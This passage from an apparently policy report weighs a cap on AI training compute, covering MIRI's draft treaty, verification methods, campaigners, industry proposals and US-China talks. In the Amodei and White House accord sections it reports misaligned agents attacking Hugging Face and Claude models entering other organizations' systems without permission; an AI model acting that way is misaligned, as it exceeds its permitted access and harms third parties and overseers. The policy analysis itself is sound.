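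If a company broke the rule, other countries would want to know whether its government had been involved. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to find out. A cloud company or host government should normally notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so a government that reports one is probably acting in good faith, and one that stays silent may be complicit. MIRI's agreement requires a government that discovers a forbidden run to stop it and report it.

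### Loss of control: governments inspect one another

Under the loss-of-control rationale, the government itself may break the rule by running a secret project or protecting a national company that is close to a breakthrough. Rivals would then have little reason to trust its assurances and would want to check compliance themselves. Scher and colleagues single out the United States and China, each of which would have to be confident that the other had not hidden chips while officially searching for them.

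Inspectors would also have to look inside the leading AI companies. Baker and colleagues explain that testing a company's public products isn't enough, because the tests would miss any model used only internally, a dishonest company might recognize the tests and cheat, and a model's behavior doesn't show how the company trained it. The first problem is the most serious here, since the danger may arise before release.

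The rule determines how closely inspectors would have to look. If a ceiling were low enough that every permitted model was safe to run, they would mainly have to check whether anyone was training a new model above it. Scher and colleagues think this is much easier than finding out what people are using a finished model for. A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes would require the harder check. Inspectors would have to find out whether a company's engineers were using their newest model to improve its successor or only to test its safety, and both might happen on the same chips on the same day.

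A misuse ceiling could exempt most military and intelligence computers, but a ceiling against loss of control can't, because a secret government project might well use them. MIRI's agreement would allow less intrusive checks on these computers, with more automated equipment and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may find this unfair.

Their draft also includes challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and each country could receive up to 20 such visits a year. But an inspection needs the consent of every member of the governing council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own soil. Baker and colleagues note, however, that other governments could treat a lack of cooperation as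 a sign of guilt, as they do with nuclear weapons.

### How MIRI's agreement would work

MIRI's agreement is the most detailed plan for enforcing a low limit on training compute, and it starts by registering chips. Within 120 days, each government would find every sizable cluster on its territory and either move it to a monitored site or install monitoring where it already was. The government would then give an international technical body a list of the chips with their locations and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners would still own their chips and could use them remotely.

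Scher and colleagues would start monitoring with the largest sites. They expect clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to be monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest clusters, which is inconsistent with the 120-day deadline in their own draft.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data center. This is probably the easiest part of the plan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make nearly all the main processors for AI chips. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors may have to watch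 more factories in the future.

The agreement requires registration of "covered chip clusters," meaning groups of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have a fast connection, or work together over a network. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that would spare people with gaming computers but still make it impractical to reach 10^24 FLOP on unregistered hardware.

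In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit to the definition. A cluster now also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total (the amount in 16 H100s), even if their computing speed is below the limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the original definition did not adequately address training spread over many small sites. MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of such a run and make it much easier to detect.

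Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing the 16-chip limit is "likely to be challenging." They chose it partly because a lower limit would be even less feasible, although they say governments might eventually have to lower it to eight. Satellites and electricity records don't help find clusters this small. Scher and colleagues rate sales records and inspections as only somewhat useful for a government searching its own territory for clusters of this size. The remaining methods are mandatory reporting, payments to owners who bring in their chips, and police work against smugglers. These would probably find most small clusters, because most owners obey the law, but they probably couldn't reliably find the clusters of owners who don't.

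The agreement requires advance approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. To declare a run and get this approval, developers would hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training.

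Inspectors would also compare the code with a list of approved training methods, because a new method could make a permitted run as productive as a forbidden one. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

Between declared runs, inspectors would have to check that registered chips were only running existing models. One option is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would make training impractical but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

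The final part of the agreement would restrict research on better ways to train general AI systems, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, and place auditors in some companies.

Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work, so inspectors might be able to follow a large share of them. But a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to work on an entirely new approach. In his talk, Scher called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points. He warned that checking would become much harder if AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors could no longer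 rely on following people.

To enforce a ceiling meant to prevent misuse, governments could rely mainly on registration, sales records and customer checks, and leave out the joint approval of training runs. As training methods improved, they would still have to either restrict research or lower the ceiling and search for ever smaller clusters.

### Which methods are ready?

Baker and colleagues reviewed the research on verification and interviewed 18 experts. They divide verification into checking that declared computing is what its owner says it is and checking that there is no undeclared computing, in known data centers or hidden ones. Of the six approaches they compare, three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies), two use equipment attached to the chips from outside, and one uses security features inside them.

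The approaches that rely on people are the closest to ready, since governments could set up a whistleblower program without new technology. But nobody knows how well it would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A large secret project needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. A training run on 116 chips might need only a handful of people, so this approach also works better under a high ceiling.

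Inspectors could eventually get the most exact answers from security features inside the chips. A chip might keep a tamper-proof record of its work, so that a developer could prove it had stayed below a FLOP limit without revealing the model. But Baker and colleagues found that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Design flaws usually can't be repaired once a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

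Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 study, expect that developing features good enough for an agreement between rival states would take two to five years. The main existing technology, confidential computing, encrypts data even while a chip is processing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, confidential computing did not work for jobs that use several AI chips at once, whereas the largest training runs use many thousands.

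Monitoring equipment outside the chips can be added to existing data centers, and inspectors would not have to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data center. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matched the fingerprints. This could reveal undeclared work at a known site, but it is not designed to find undeclared sites.

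Inspectors could also use power meters to detect training. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use follows a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for finding this pattern with a meter outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It was less reliable when the operator did try to hide it, and all the tests used simulated data.

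A meter that detects training also doesn't measure how much has taken place, which is what a compute ceiling limits. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that inspectors can learn little about the amount of undeclared computing from power readings alone. Inspectors would need to combine the readings with other evidence, such as the results of repeating part of the declared work on a computer they trust.

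Governments would not necessarily have to wait for better technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often take its place. If inspectors can walk through a data center, count the chips and see that half are switched off, they don't need secure chips that report the same thing. This is realistic for a few hundred large sites, but inspecting every cluster the size of a university lab's would take an enormous staff.

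### Trade secrets, privacy and surveillance

The verification methods that are ready now are also the most intrusive. Until better technology exists, people from a rival country would have to enter data centers, question engineers and read training code. Code and model parameters are among an AI company's most valuable possessions, and a government may regard them as military secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring equipment could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

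Training data can also include medical records, bank details and private messages. MIRI's agreement would give inspectors access to the data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. A hospital or a university group could easily do a run of that size for a project unrelated to superintelligence. Even if the project qualified for one of the agreement's exemptions, someone would have to look at it first to decide whether it did.

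Several precautions would partly address these concerns. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would work under supervision and could not take data away. Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries examine the monitoring devices and use identical designs. Inspectors could also run their tests on a sealed computer that both sides guard and that releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail." These precautions would probably make inspection of a few large companies acceptable, if their governments were worried enough. They seem harder to apply at thousands of small companies and laboratories.

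The broadest objection is that the system would give governments dangerous powers over their own citizens. A government that knows who owns every sizable group of AI chips, approves training runs and tracks where researchers work could use these powers against its critics. The research limits may also conflict with freedom of speech. American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional.

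Baker and colleagues would limit the danger by leaving small-scale computing alone. They see this partly as an advantage because it restricts a government's reach, but it also means giving up on a low cap on training compute.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, and propose international control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. These precedents show that such powers are possible, but not that governments would use the new ones well. Scher and colleagues' main reply is that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

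This reply is strong for someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, because the surveillance would then prevent a much greater concentration of power. It is weak for a government that fears only misuse. Such a government would have to show that registering every cluster as large as a university lab's would prevent more harm than screening DNA orders or repairing software, since those measures require it to know far less about what its citizens do with their computers.

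## Who supports a ceiling on each ground?

Most people who campaign for a limit on AI training do so because they fear losing control of AI. Those who worry mainly about misuse tend to ask instead for safety tests, export controls on chips or better protection of model parameters. The leading AI companies and the US government have not asked for a compute ceiling on either ground, although they now acknowledge both dangers.

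### Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence

MIRI calls most explicitly for a compute ceiling, mainly because it fears misalignment. Most other campaigners who share this fear want governments to ban superintelligence itself, but do not specify a compute limit.

The nonprofit ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded and leads, uses its *Campaign Statement* to urge Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, and it makes similar appeals in Britain and Germany. It defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation." Inspectors could not check a planned training run against that definition, so a treaty would need something they can measure in advance. Miotti's 2023 draft treaty used compute as its measure, but the campaign statement gives no figure.

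Miotti's reasons are mostly about loss of control. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because attackers might use it, but in *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, Miotti treated the model as a sign that AI systems themselves, "not just humans," are becoming threats. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), Miotti argued that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. After the attack on Hugging Face, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot."

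A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, suggests that Britain, which does not have a leading position in AI, could begin by prohibiting the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. A domestic ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but would do little to restrain the American and Chinese companies.

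The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the best-known statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The signers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. They did not ask for a compute ceiling, and a signer might instead want governments to enforce the prohibition by testing what models can do. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, argues for hard caps on compute in *Keep the Future Human*.

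The institute's 2023 open letter came closer to a ceiling by calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. This would have temporarily limited new models, though the letter defined the limit by comparison with GPT-4 and did not specify a number of FLOP.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement could include a compute ceiling, but it could instead consist of waiting periods or limits on automated research.

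Among elected politicians, Sanders and Casar have come closest to proposing a ceiling. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) summarizes their bill, giving the risk of autonomous AI escaping human control as the reason for it and mentioning prison sentences of up to 20 years. Casar has also talked about biological weapons, so the bill has more than one rationale.

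| Who | Main fear | Request | Compute ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Loss of control | An agreement that forbids new training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Yes |
| Aguirre | Loss of control | Caps on the compute for training and running AI | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar | Loss of control, with some concern about misuse | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause for systems trained on 10^25 or more operations | Temporary |
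| ControlAI | Loss of control | An international ban on superintelligence | Not in its campaign statement |
| Signers of the 2025 statement | Mainly loss of control | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | No |

Support for a ban on superintelligence is only weak evidence of support for a compute ceiling. A politician who believes superintelligence is decades away can endorse a ban on it without expecting the ban to affect companies today. Endorsing a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP means telling companies to stop training the models they plan to sell next year.

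### What people worried about misuse ask for

Most governments already have laws and agencies for keeping dangerous weapons away from terrorists. Since 2004, a UN Security Council resolution has required all states to prevent non-state actors from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments could treat advanced AI chips a little like the ingredients of such weapons, by tracking shipments, licensing exports and pursuing smugglers.

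These measures can make it harder for a hostile group to train its own model, but they don't limit the size of anyone's training run. An American company with a million chips could still use all of them in a single training run. The other measures usually proposed against misuse also allow large runs. Tests before release keep a dangerous model from customers after the developer has trained it, and better security keeps thieves from copying it.

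Dario Amodei of Anthropic held roughly this position earlier in 2026. He said biological weapons worried him most, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*. He wanted narrow rules based on evidence, Quartz reports, and wrote that the United States "should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party.

Anthropic still wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China and to require tests of frontier models. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for both in September. The government could then block the most advanced models if they proved unsafe (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A model that passed would be legal regardless of how much compute the company had used.

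No major company or government appears to be asking for a compute ceiling to prevent misuse alone. One reason is that less restrictive measures can stop much of the misuse of closed models. Another is that a country can aim export controls at its rivals, while a ceiling low enough to prevent misuse would also stop its own companies from training larger models.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

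In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says he has become more cautious because AI systems now help to build their successors, which has made AI advance much faster since about the summer of 2026. He thinks that if companies leave this process unchecked, it could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar misalignment could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he also rejects the idea that the attack was one company's failure.

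The two developments that changed Amodei's mind both concern loss of control. Neither involved people using AI to do harm, although he lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI and had earlier warned about biological weapons.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress." They would need government help because some kinds of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments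 would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they could verify compliance.

Amodei is not asking for a compute ceiling, and training runs could keep growing under his plan. He says that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He wants companies to take enough time to align and protect their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the most feasible global agreement would be one against misuse, banning a few obviously dangerous uses of AI such as producing biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to get rival governments to test models before release for cyber and biological risks, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest of the three would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which would address the danger that prompted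 his essay.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, quickly agreed that companies should "pace the frontier." He called the plan for outside evaluators a "great idea," said OpenAI would adopt it, and welcomed federal safety standards. He also said the company could act without waiting for new laws or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centers, so Musk is not a neutral judge of the company. Both men endorsed a slower pace in general terms, not a particular limit on training.

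A company that believes AI is developing too fast is reluctant to slow down alone, because competitors may take its customers and safety won't improve if they carry on as before. An executive can therefore sincerely want a rule for everyone while continuing to race without one. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an executive's support is sincere or just good publicity. Support for a specific bill that would cost the executive's own company money would be firmer evidence of sincerity.

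### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading for anyone who has followed the campaigns, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. He signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use the name too.

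The signers agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord.

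The accord's monitoring layer covers both misuse and loss of control. Companies are to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which mostly concern misuse. They are also to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," which describes misalignment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links this wording to a series of incidents at three of the signing companies. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission.

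None of the four layers limits training compute, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the signers wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

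*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start," but David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord shows that the administration can acknowledge unintended behavior by AI systems without accepting that the government must limit those systems. Supporters of a ceiling may therefore find it easier to persuade officials that the danger exists than to persuade them to impose a limit.

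### What the United States and China have discussed

A ceiling would be of little use without both the United States and China. Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, the American side reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks (Stan 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). This topic could cover attacks by criminals or government hackers, and perhaps by AI agents that nobody had instructed to attack.

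Trump and Xi reached no formal agreement on AI. They did agree to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. American officials had already announced plans for an incident line, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

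Such a channel could help with either misuse or loss of control. If thousands of AI agents running on American servers attacked a Chinese hospital network, the Chinese government would not know at first whether it faced American spies, criminals or a company's runaway experiment. A quick call could prevent retaliation and help engineers find and shut down the servers. But the channel would help only after an incident, which a compute ceiling is supposed to prevent.

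Xi has talked about control of AI more than Trump has. In September he called publicly for AI to remain "under human control." *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. Both leaders repeated these positions in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

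Chinese policy documents also mention loss of control. A safety framework that a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 lists preventing it among its principles and warns that AI could spread knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Concern about loss of control does not commit China to a limit on training, though. A government can interpret "human control" as a duty to supervise domestic companies, and the Chinese leadership has its own reasons for wanting AI to stay under state control.

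After the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounded like a more specific result, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He ranked this among the main achievements of the trip (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). But neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

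| Contact | Subject or result | Relation to the two fears |
|---|---|---|
| American preparations, early September | AI-directed cyberattacks | Mostly misuse, but could include attacks by agents acting on their own |
| Washington, late September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel | Could help after an incident of either kind |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans should be involved in military decisions | Human control over the use of force, not over training |

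The military understanding addresses a different problem from loss of control, though the two are related. Requiring an officer to approve each strike can prevent a machine from starting a battle by mistake, but it doesn't stop a company from training a system that nobody can correct. The officer might also rely on that system's advice. Both countries could follow the rule while training ever larger models.

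### Restricting others or restraining oneself

Governments have long accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries have nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire them. Under a similar rule against AI misuse, the United States and China could license a few companies with excellent security to train large models and forbid everyone else to do so. This would suit the two leading countries, which could describe it as counter-terrorism.

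Countries other than the United States and China would have less reason to support a ceiling meant to prevent misuse. They would depend on American or Chinese companies for the best models, and those companies could raise prices or cut off access. They might also doubt that the ceiling's real purpose was to stop terrorists. Some smaller states would rather help write the rules, and The Straits Times has reported that Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety.

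A ceiling meant to prevent loss of control has to bind the strongest developers, so it could not exempt the licensed companies. This is its main political weakness, but rivals may also accept it more easily because it binds them equally, and neither side has to trust the other with a more dangerous technology than its own.

The same ceiling can require a larger sacrifice from the country that is ahead. Suppose the largest training runs are 5 × 10^26 FLOP in one country and 5 × 10^25 FLOP (an invented figure) in its rival. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would cut the largest new runs 500-fold in the leading country and 50-fold in the other, so the leader would lose its tenfold advantage in new models. If both countries instead agreed to increase their largest runs by no more than threefold a year, runs growing at that limit would reach 4.5 × 10^27 and 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP after two years, and the leader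 would still be ten times ahead.

This helps explain why Amodei prefers a speed limit. He wants to keep the American lead, and he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. ABC News reports that he compared the idea to Cold War treaties, which capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. The country that is behind may like a speed limit less, because it would preserve that country's disadvantage. China might also have to accept the limit while the United States blocked chip sales to it, as Anthropic wants.

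Miotti and the RUSI commentary have an answer to the charge that powerful states will never restrain themselves. They say that no state benefits if anyone builds a system that nobody can control. How persuasive this is depends on how likely a government thinks loss of control would be. Take a world without superintelligence as the baseline, and let W be what the government would gain by building it first and keeping control, D the damage if it lost control, and p the chance of that. Building it is worthwhile only if

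(1 − p)W > pD, or equivalently p < W / (W + D).

If the damage from losing control would be ten times as large as the gain from building the system, the government should build it only if it puts the chance of losing control below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the damage would be a hundred times as large, the limit is about 1%. So a government that estimates the risk at 20% should welcome a ban in either case, but one that estimates it at 2% might still race if it expects the damage to be only ten times the gain.

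A government above these limits might race anyway if it expected its rival to build the system first. Holding back would not remove the risk of disaster, and the government would lose the contest if the rival succeeded. To hold back, it would need confidence that the rival had stopped too, which is why supporters of a loss-of-control ceiling emphasize verification. Misuse poses less of a dilemma because a government can screen DNA orders or prosecute smugglers without waiting for its rival.

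The misuse rationale wins support more easily, but mostly for measures weaker than a ceiling. The loss-of-control rationale is a better argument for binding the leading developers, but it persuades only governments that take the danger seriously enough to give up an advantage. Amodei's September essay suggests that incidents can change how seriously people take the danger, but the White House's response suggests that an incident with little damage may not be enough.

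### The case against binding limits

Trump's position partly reflects a worry that regulation would slow innovation, and many American officials fear that China would use any pause to catch up. Voluntary controls are also quicker to change than a treaty when a new danger appears.

His reliance on the Department of Justice makes some sense for misuse but less for loss of control. Prosecutors can charge someone who uses AI to attack a power grid, and the threat of prison deters many criminals, although it is less likely to deter a terrorist who expects to die. A prison sentence cannot deter an AI system, and punishing a careless developer afterwards would be useless if the system could no longer be shut down. Prosecutors might still encourage caution by pursuing companies over smaller incidents.

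A weakness of the voluntary approach is that the companies have much to gain from lenient treatment. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation is a reason to want outside auditors with legal powers as well as auditors the companies choose and pay, though the report doesn't show that it influenced policy.

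Defenders of open-weight models have a different objection, because a rule against misuse would affect those models most. They fear that governments will ban models that students, small firms and poorer countries can run and study for themselves, leaving the same abilities to a few large companies that could still misuse them or charge whatever they liked.

A ceiling meant to prevent loss of control could restrict open models less if it were high enough. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would restrict the largest closed developers, while open models the size of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would be well below the limit. MIRI's ceiling would forbid new models of either size. People who want to protect open models may therefore care more about the level of the ceiling than about the reason for it.

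### Would a ceiling entrench the leading companies?

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic." The suspicion is understandable because Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI," and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

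A company can profit from a rule and still be right that it is necessary. Airlines benefit when safety standards keep out cheap and reckless competitors, and so do passengers. It is more useful to ask whether a particular rule protects the leading companies more than safety requires.

Licensing is the kind of limit most likely to protect leading companies from competition. A company with thousands of employees can afford auditors, secure data centers and lawyers, but a new competitor may have to pay for all of them before it has any customers. The leading companies might also help write the standards and choose ones they already meet. If a rule against misuse let only approved companies train large models, it could create a lasting cartel.

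A ceiling without exemptions would hurt the leading companies more, because they could no longer sell a much larger model each year. But it could still protect them if they kept their existing models. A newcomer limited to 10^24 FLOP would have a 500th of the compute that xAI used for Grok 4. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newcomer could match Grok 4 after about 2.7 years; at threefold a year, it would take about 5.7 years.

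MIRI's restrictions on research into better methods would make this advantage last longer. Governments could respond by regulating the prices of existing models, requiring companies to share access, or making them give up the largest models as well. Miotti's 2023 draft would have made companies give up the largest models, which would have hurt current users much more than the other two options.

The cartel objection, like the objection to government surveillance, is weaker if the alternative is a race to superintelligence, because the winner might gain far more power than a protected seller of today's models. People have more reason to worry about the cartel than the race if they expect AI to progress gradually, with several competitors close behind the leader, and less if they expect recursive self-improvement to carry one company far ahead.

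### What the public thinks

Public concern about AI is broad, but polling gives little indication of whether people fear misuse or loss of control. In a national Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper's article doesn't mention any question about training compute.

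"Serious harm to society" can mean a terrorist attack, a system that escapes human control, or millions of lost jobs. Someone who agreed that companies had done too little might want stricter rules on customers, or a complete halt. Of the respondents, 73% agreed that companies had done too little and 55% said that slowing down would be good, so at least 18% shared the worry about companies without endorsing slower development, let alone a ceiling.

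The poll's timing may also have raised the numbers. It took place shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity and Amodei published his essay. Berkowitz describes that period as the week when the safety debate "broke into the public consciousness." Some of the concern may fade if no further incidents occur.

A more useful poll would ask whether governments should forbid companies to train AI models above a certain size, even if this delayed useful products. Pollsters could give half the respondents terrorism as the reason and the other half loss of control, then compare the answers. They would also have to explain what training compute is, because few people have needed to know.

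Voters could also support a ceiling for reasons unrelated to misuse or loss of control. Many communities oppose new data centers because of electricity demand and power costs, and some of their residents might welcome any rule that reduced the need to build more. Their support could help a ceiling pass, but it would be unreliable, because a company might satisfy them by building its own power plant without making its models any safer.

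## Can one agreement serve both aims, and when could its ceiling be lifted?

Governments and voters with different fears could support the same agreement. Scher and colleagues designed MIRI's treaty mainly to prevent misalignment, but they point out that a halt would also reduce misuse and mass unemployment, so people who aren't worried about misalignment might support it too. Whether those people would get the protection they want depends on how governments design the agreement.

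### One threshold can trigger several tests

American bills on frontier AI all cover misuse through weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and most already cover loss of control too, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, includes both in one definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, whether a model helped someone make a weapon or evaded its developer's control.

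Anthropic (2026) takes the same approach in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a legislative proposal published in June. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results, and an independent evaluator would review their assessment. If a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards, a government agency could seek fines, block the release of further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use, but none of these remedies would stop a training run.

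A single threshold works for testing, as it does for reporting, because it only determines which companies have to run the tests, so it can be set far below the level at which any of the four dangers begins. As an invented example, suppose dangerous hacking skills appear at 10^26 FLOP and loss of control becomes possible at 10^28. A testing threshold of 10^25 would cover models with either danger, and the tests would then show which dangers each model posed.

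A ban at 10^25 FLOP would forbid many harmless models, while a ban at 10^28 would permit models with dangerous hacking skills across a hundredfold range of training compute. No later test can correct either mistake, so negotiators have to decide in advance which danger the limit is meant to prevent. They would also have to drop Anthropic's revenue and spending conditions. At Heim and Koessler's prices, compute for a 10^27 FLOP run would cost about $700 million, so a new company with no revenue could in principle train such a model and remain exempt.

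Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, and suggests lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities. Amodei wrote the same month that governments may need "more aggressive regulatory measures" if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

### Three designs for a ceiling

Suppose a university laboratory plans to train a biology model on genetic sequences with 10^23 FLOP, and a leading company plans to train a general model with 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. The biology model might help an expert redesign a virus, but it could not escape anyone's control. The general model might both help attackers and be hard to control.

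The simplest design is one ceiling justified by both fears. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one at 10^25 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals. Their ceiling would forbid the general model but allow the biology model, which would use only a hundredth of the permitted compute. Someone who fears only loss of control could accept that, but someone who fears engineered viruses could not. Lowering the ceiling below 10^23 FLOP to forbid the biology model would also forbid every new general model as large as GPT-3.

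A single ceiling may also come early enough to prevent one danger but too late to prevent the other. Barnett argues that if a model that enables catastrophic biological attacks already exists, governments would also have to monitor how people run models. Inspectors would look for prohibited work, such as weapons development, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would have to inspect even small clusters if those could run the dangerous model.

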